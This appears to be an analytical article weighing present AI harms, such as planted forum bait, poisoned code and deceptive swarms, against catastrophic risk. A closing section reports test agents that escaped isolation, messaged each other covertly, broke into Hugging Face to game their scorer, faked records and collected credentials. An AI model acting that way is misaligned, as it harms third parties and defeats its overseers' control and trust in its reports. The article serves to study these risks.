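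The rabies story shows how badly a protest's target and its victim can be mismatched. The forum's members set out to embarrass the AI industry but mostly embarrassed DuckDuckGo, a company that had been courting people like them. DuckDuckGo lets people turn its AI features off, and earlier the same month, as Dellinger notes, it had released a browser extension that promoted its "No AI" search. It uses other companies' models and has 0.67% of the world's search market, compared with 91.25% for Google, according to figures in Exame.

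The forum members published bait in a public place and hoped that an AI system would pick it up. Self-help is also a poor description of this, because DuckDuckGo hadn't taken a member's work against their will. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the tactic works in much the same way as the methods companies use to promote their brands in AI answers.

A better defence is that the stunt was satire that exposed a real weakness. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the forum because the posts are clearly satire and so wouldn't generally count as misleading under its policy. That is reasonable for people who read the forum, but someone who asks a search engine a question never sees the forum. The stunt led DuckDuckGo to promise improvements, but Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the same weakness without showing the public anything false.

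The rabies story did little harm because it was ridiculous and easy to disprove. The same method would be much harder to justify if the invented claim were about a drug dose. Jezebel found the episode very funny but still worried about political groups using the method for serious ends.

Poison Fountain is harder to excuse than the pictures or the jokes because its errors are designed to go unnoticed. If it worked, an AI company might lose some customers, but programmers who trusted the faulty code and people who used their software would suffer first. Protesters have less harmful ways to punish a company whose crawler ignores a site's rules. Cloudflare's maze, for example, wastes a crawler's time with true sentences, which wouldn't cause wrong answers if some ended up in a model.

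## How these harms compare with catastrophic risks

False phone numbers, planted recommendations and altered photographs hurt particular people without causing society to collapse. Some AI researchers worry more about events that could kill a large part of humanity or end human control over the future. They call the most extreme possibilities existential risks. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, uses the term for outcomes that would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive.

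| | Manipulation and poisoning | Catastrophic risk from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | From a silly answer to fraud, humiliation or dangerous medical advice | Deaths or loss of human control on a very large scale, up to extinction |
| Probability | Already happening, often at an unknown rate | Unknown; most estimates are expert opinion |
| Reversibility | Developers can often correct the system, but victims may not recover what they lost | Extinction is permanent; people might recover from a smaller catastrophe |
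| People affected | Those who trust the answers, and third parties such as the women in Grok's altered images | Potentially everyone, including people not yet born |
| Kind of evidence | Experiments, investigations and some known victims | Theory, expert surveys, experiments and a few incidents |

The evidence that manipulation causes harm is weaker than it appears in the table. Researchers have shown many times that chatbots repeat planted text, but they have identified few people who lost money or suffered health problems because of it. The lack of an AI catastrophe so far is weak evidence that none will happen, because the systems that worry people most are new or don't exist yet.

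### A ranking that turns on two guesses

A calculation with invented figures shows why reasonable people can rank these harms differently. Suppose manipulated AI answers will cause 1,000 deaths over the next ten years, and spending a certain sum of money on the problem would prevent a tenth of them, saving 100 lives.

Suppose also that an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, that its probability over the same ten years is p, and that the same sum would remove a fraction r of that risk. The expected number of lives saved is

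p × r × 8 billion.

| Probability of catastrophe (p) | Expected deaths | Lives saved if r is 1 in 10,000 | Lives saved if r is 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 million | 40,000 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 800 | 0.8 |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 0.8 | 0.0008 |

Catastrophe causes more expected deaths than manipulation in every row, but spending to prevent it saves more than 100 lives in only two of the six cases. The two options break even when p × r is 1 in 80 million. Even someone who thinks catastrophe is quite likely should therefore spend this money on preventing manipulation if they believe the money would hardly reduce the risk of catastrophe.

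There is some evidence on what experts believe about p. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% probability that human-level AI could lead to outcomes such as extinction. That figure is a judgement, since there is no record of past cases to count, and it depends on human-level AI arriving. I know of no comparable figure for r, which could be negative if the money went to something that made matters worse.

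Counting deaths also leaves out most of the harm from manipulation, such as fraud and humiliation. It leaves out future generations too, and including them would make the harm from extinction enormously greater. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, think we should include them.

### Present harms first

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the dangers of language models. Three days later Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, replied in a statement from DAIR (2023), Gebru's research institute.

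They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to help people recognise machine-made media. But they thought its talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from harms already under way. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking people's data, synthetic media was spreading, and power was concentrating in a few hands. They blamed longtermism for the neglect of these harms.

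Their case is partly about responsibility. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. Anyone who talks about an AI system as if it had a will of its own can easily forget that a company chose to build and sell it. They wanted the law to require developers to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for their products' output.

They also objected that artists, gig workers, migrants facing automated border controls and people traumatised by filtering AI output had a lot at stake but little say in the debate. Mitchell, who by then worked at the AI company Hugging Face, said that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

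*Nature*'s editors argued similarly in a 2023 editorial and added a political argument. They thought that portraying AI as all-powerful encourages countries to race to develop it, attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. In the calculation above, they feared that r is negative. They also complained that executives and technologists from similar backgrounds dominated the debate.

The editorial objected to the scenario in which AI itself threatens humanity, not to worrying about catastrophes in general. It warned that an arms race in AI weapons was already making catastrophic conflict more likely.

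The strongest argument for focusing on present harms is that they are easier to act on. Investigators can often find the company responsible, and some remedies are cheap and easy to test, such as having AI systems take a business's phone number only from its own website. The argument is weaker as a reason to dismiss catastrophic risks, because a hypothetical danger can still be serious and a warning that suits a company's interests may still be correct.

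### Catastrophic risks first

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) criticizes *Nature*'s editorial in his paper *Big bang, low bar*. He argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Dismissing the risk of extinction therefore requires much stronger evidence than taking it seriously. Price thinks *Nature*'s editors could not have had that evidence, particularly since several leading AI scientists disagreed with them.

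Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its boosters fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than 1 in 100,000 launches, while the engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might threaten everybody.

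In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and others signed the best-known public statement of concern, a single sentence published with the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", but does not rank extinction above fraud, bias or propaganda. A preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), mentions a broad range of urgent risks from AI and explains that people found it difficult to raise the most severe ones.

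Critics of Price's principle can raise the problem of Pascal's mugging. If we must act on any tiny chance of an enormous loss, anyone can make demands on us by inventing a big enough loss. Price accepts that the worry is reasonable. He responds by relying on the expertise of those giving the warning, and he points out that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny.

That seems a good enough reason to investigate the risk, but the principle is only about p, and how much to spend also depends on r. A ship's captain who takes icebergs seriously can slow down, which everyone knows helps, but people who accept a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe may have no idea which measures would reduce it.

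Other critics dispute the probability itself. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, re-examines two 2025 works that predict disaster within about a decade. He traces both to the same argument, in which AI rapidly improves itself, becomes far more intelligent than us, and turns out to have goals that are lethal to us. The argument needs all three steps to hold. If each step had, for illustration, a 50% probability given the ones before it, the probability of all three would be 12.5%. Scepticism about each step can therefore lower the estimate a lot and still leave a risk far above Price's limit.

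### The view that there is no need to choose

Some researchers think the choice between addressing present harms and preventing catastrophe is a false one. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that fixing today's problems could also help prevent extinction. Price agrees that the two need to be addressed together, because the same laws and institutions will have to deal with both and because early decisions about a technology can limit later ones.

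The two kinds of harm overlap in some cases. Planted text can install a backdoor in an agent, and stories about misbehaving AI in the training data may affect how a model acts, so work on cleaner training data could reduce both. The disclosure that Gebru and her colleagues demanded would help people look for propaganda in training text and investigate why an agent turned to hacking.

Because some measures address both present harms and catastrophic risks, people working on the two problems have less reason to treat each other as opponents. Funders still have to set priorities, because other measures help with only one. Checking airline phone numbers can protect customers from fraudsters, and better test environments can help stop an agent from escaping, but neither measure helps with the other problem. Even a measure that helps with both may do less for either than a specialised one.

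### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

Critics of the debate about extinction risk from AI often claim that it distracts from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in the UK.

The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, with one group reading about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third studies,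 they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much impact it would have.

Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim were right, the same headlines should have lowered concern about immediate harms. The evidence for that was inconsistent:

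| Rating of immediate harms after existential headlines | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |

The fall of 0.42 is the kind of result distraction would produce, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. From the published figures, I estimate that the third study is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. This is good evidence against a large drop in concern, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

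Participants in the third study thought immediate harms (such as job losses or biased decisions) were more likely than existential ones (such as extinction), but they gave both about the same score for impact. A ten-point scale is therefore probably a poor guide to how people would trade one against the other.

The experiments also tested distraction in a setting where it was least likely, because participants could give two risks high scores without choosing between them. Newspapers have limited space, parliaments have limited time, and research funders have limited money, so what they give to one risk is not available for another. The experiments also show little about the effect of years of coverage, since participants read only five headlines in one sitting. The researchers asked some participants about petitions and government policies, but the article's main results don't cover those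 answers.

Answering the institutional question would take different data. Researchers could compare grants, bills and regulators' staff numbers before and after the warnings of 2023, using a country or funder that heard fewer warnings as a comparison. If total spending on both problems rose, the worry that they compete for resources would be harder to sustain. Spending might also have moved from one problem to the other without any change in public opinion.

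Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich, and his data support that for attitudes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction haven't led to sustained public action, and cite evidence that concern about AI rises when people hear about nearer harms, such as threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, public interest in present harms may help campaigners against catastrophic risk more than it draws attention away from them.

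### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh questions the division in another way. She describes a "decisive" view, in which an existential catastrophe comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by an AI far more intelligent than people. She proposes an "accumulative" view, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

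She explains the difference by treating the world as a system of connected parts, such as the economy, politics and the military. In the decisive case, one AI disrupts all of them at once, and each gain in power makes the next one easier. In the accumulative case, different AI systems do limited damage in different places. This damage spreads from part to part and combines, and each part becomes less able to correct itself.

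Her example is a fictional 2040 in which personalized propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

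Evidence supports parts of this scenario. People do use AI to deceive others, and Kasirzadeh cites research on how failures spread through power grids and financial markets. But the scenario also requires the harms to reinforce one another faster than society can repair them, and there is no evidence that they would.

A toy model shows how society's ability to survive a shock can depend on how quickly it recovers from AI-related harms. Suppose society starts with a resilience of 100, loses 3 points a year to these harms and regains 2. It collapses if a shock is larger than its remaining resilience. It would survive a shock of 70 at first, but not after 31 years. If it regained all 3 points each year, it would always survive that shock. Nobody has measured these quantities for the real world, and the cases in earlier sections include both quick and slow repairs. DuckDuckGo quickly corrected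 its false report of the president's death, but explicit images remained on Grok's platform months after its developer had promised to act.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but it gives only weak support to the idea that such a shock would be irreversible, because most economies and institutions kept working or recovered.

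Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity a strength because it would lead governments to watch for warning signs. But she leaves it to later work to define the level at which harm becomes critical, and without that it is hard to say what would prove her hypothesis wrong. The trigger in her scenario is also an attack that blacks out three continents, which would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society, so the scenario doesn't clearly separate the effect of the earlier harms from the effect of the attack.

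Her proposals for governments are easier to accept than her forecast. She recommends central control of the most advanced AI development, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons, along with separate bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find. Sharing would be useful even if nothing collapsed, because a fraud regulator and an election authority may be looking at the same network of fake websites without knowing it.

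### Swarms of invented citizens

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of a more specific route from online manipulation to large-scale harm, through groups of AI agents that pose as people. *Science* published a later version in 2026. Nick Bostrom, whose work helped shape the argument about superintelligence, is a co-author, so the two camps are not completely separate.

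"How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy" defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep stable identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts could often be detected because they posted the same text at the same time. A swarm could write a different post for each account and drop wording that attracted no support.

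The authors' central worry is false consensus. People partly judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it, and a swarm can fill a discussion with apparently separate supporters. It can also damage a crowd's collective judgement, which is often good because individual mistakes cancel out. That works only if people make their mistakes independently. When n people's errors are equally variable and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is about as reliable as the average of

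n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With 1,000 people and an invented correlation of 0.1, that is only about 10. A swarm that nudged everyone slightly in the same direction could therefore do more harm than its effect on any one person would suggest.

Schroeder and colleagues then discuss harassment that drives critics out of public life, falling trust in courts and election authorities, and finally public acceptance of "emergency" measures such as postponing an election. They present these as conditional claims about what may happen, particularly on platforms that reward engagement over authenticity.

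The early steps have the best support. The paper cites laboratory work in which language models changed people's deep-seated beliefs, and it reports that deepfakes and invented news outlets were already part of election campaigns in 2024. It does not present a case in which a swarm meeting the paper's full definition changed an election result or public trust in a court.

The best-studied older campaign is also a reason for caution. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, used Twitter accounts to try to influence Americans, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the campaign also aimed to spread distrust, and that AI removes the cost and speed limits of human staff. Both points are reasonable, but more posts don't guarantee more influence if they reach the same few people.

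The paper is least convincing on training data. It cites the Pravda network as a sign that LLM grooming is already under way, and states that false stories become fixed in a model's parameters when developers retrain it. The network's enormous output is well documented, but nobody has measured how much of it models learn in training, as discussed in the section on propaganda.

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for suspicious coordination instead of judging whether posts are true, so that no government or company has to rule on every political claim. But genuine protest can also be sudden and coordinated, and a swarm can learn to imitate it. Schroeder and colleagues therefore recommend public audits, and warn that governments could use detection tools against dissent.

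A country that postpones an election has suffered serious damage, but it can still hold one later. The harm in the swarm argument is therefore more severe than a manipulated chatbot and less severe than human extinction. The argument would support a claim of existential risk only with further steps like those in Kasirzadeh's scenario, and those steps have the least evidence.

### Agents that left their test

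Critics have less reason to call AI systems that escape human control hypothetical than they did in 2023. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company was testing its models' hacking skills with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The agents had instructions to attack practice targets, and most of them were supposed to work alone and without internet access. They found ways to leave one another messages and get online, and then attacked real systems, which nobody had told them to do.

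Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes that about 1,200 agents used the message board within a week and that 700 joined the attack. In their written reasoning, they most often said they did so to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

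Many agents already had the answers they needed but believed the scorer would reject them for cheating. OpenAI reports that the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve their results. The company also found that training had rewarded earlier forms of cheating, and that agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible.

The incident is relevant to one disputed step in the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. Many theorists expect AI systems with very different goals to seek the same means of achieving them, such as resources and freedom from interference, an idea Kasirzadeh calls the instrumental convergence thesis. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access, passwords and information that might be useful to the group, so critics can no longer dismiss this kind of behaviour as purely hypothetical.

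The other links are as uncertain as before. The agents did not improve their intelligence, and they were trying to pass a test, which is very different from trying to kill people or seize lasting power. Greenblatt found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although some faked parts of their records to fool the scorer. The known damage was also limited. The agents took some private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

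OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Someone who puts present harms first could call it an ordinary failure of corporate responsibility, in which the company ran dangerous tests on a system with a path to the internet, missed warning signs in May, and left another business to deal with the consequences. Both descriptions fit the facts. The agents' choices mattered because OpenAI had given them the means to act, which is close to what Gebru and her colleagues argued about builders.

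The attack also has something in common with a planted comment on a web page. Agents read each other's posts and sometimes adopted the goals in them. In one case, an agent recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. An assistant that obeys instructions hidden in a web page has a similar weakness, because it gives a stranger's text authority that only its user should have. A reliable way to prevent this would protect people from fraud today and might also stop one badly behaved agent from recruiting others.

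The evidence is unusually good for an incident of this kind, but it has limits. METR's investigators took no payment from OpenAI and read about 1,300 records of what agents did and how they reasoned. They did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the break-in went, and they could not check the company's own report before it came out. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of the causes would need permission to run the models involved, complete records, staff interviews and a way to search the training data. With that access, investigators could remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour went away.
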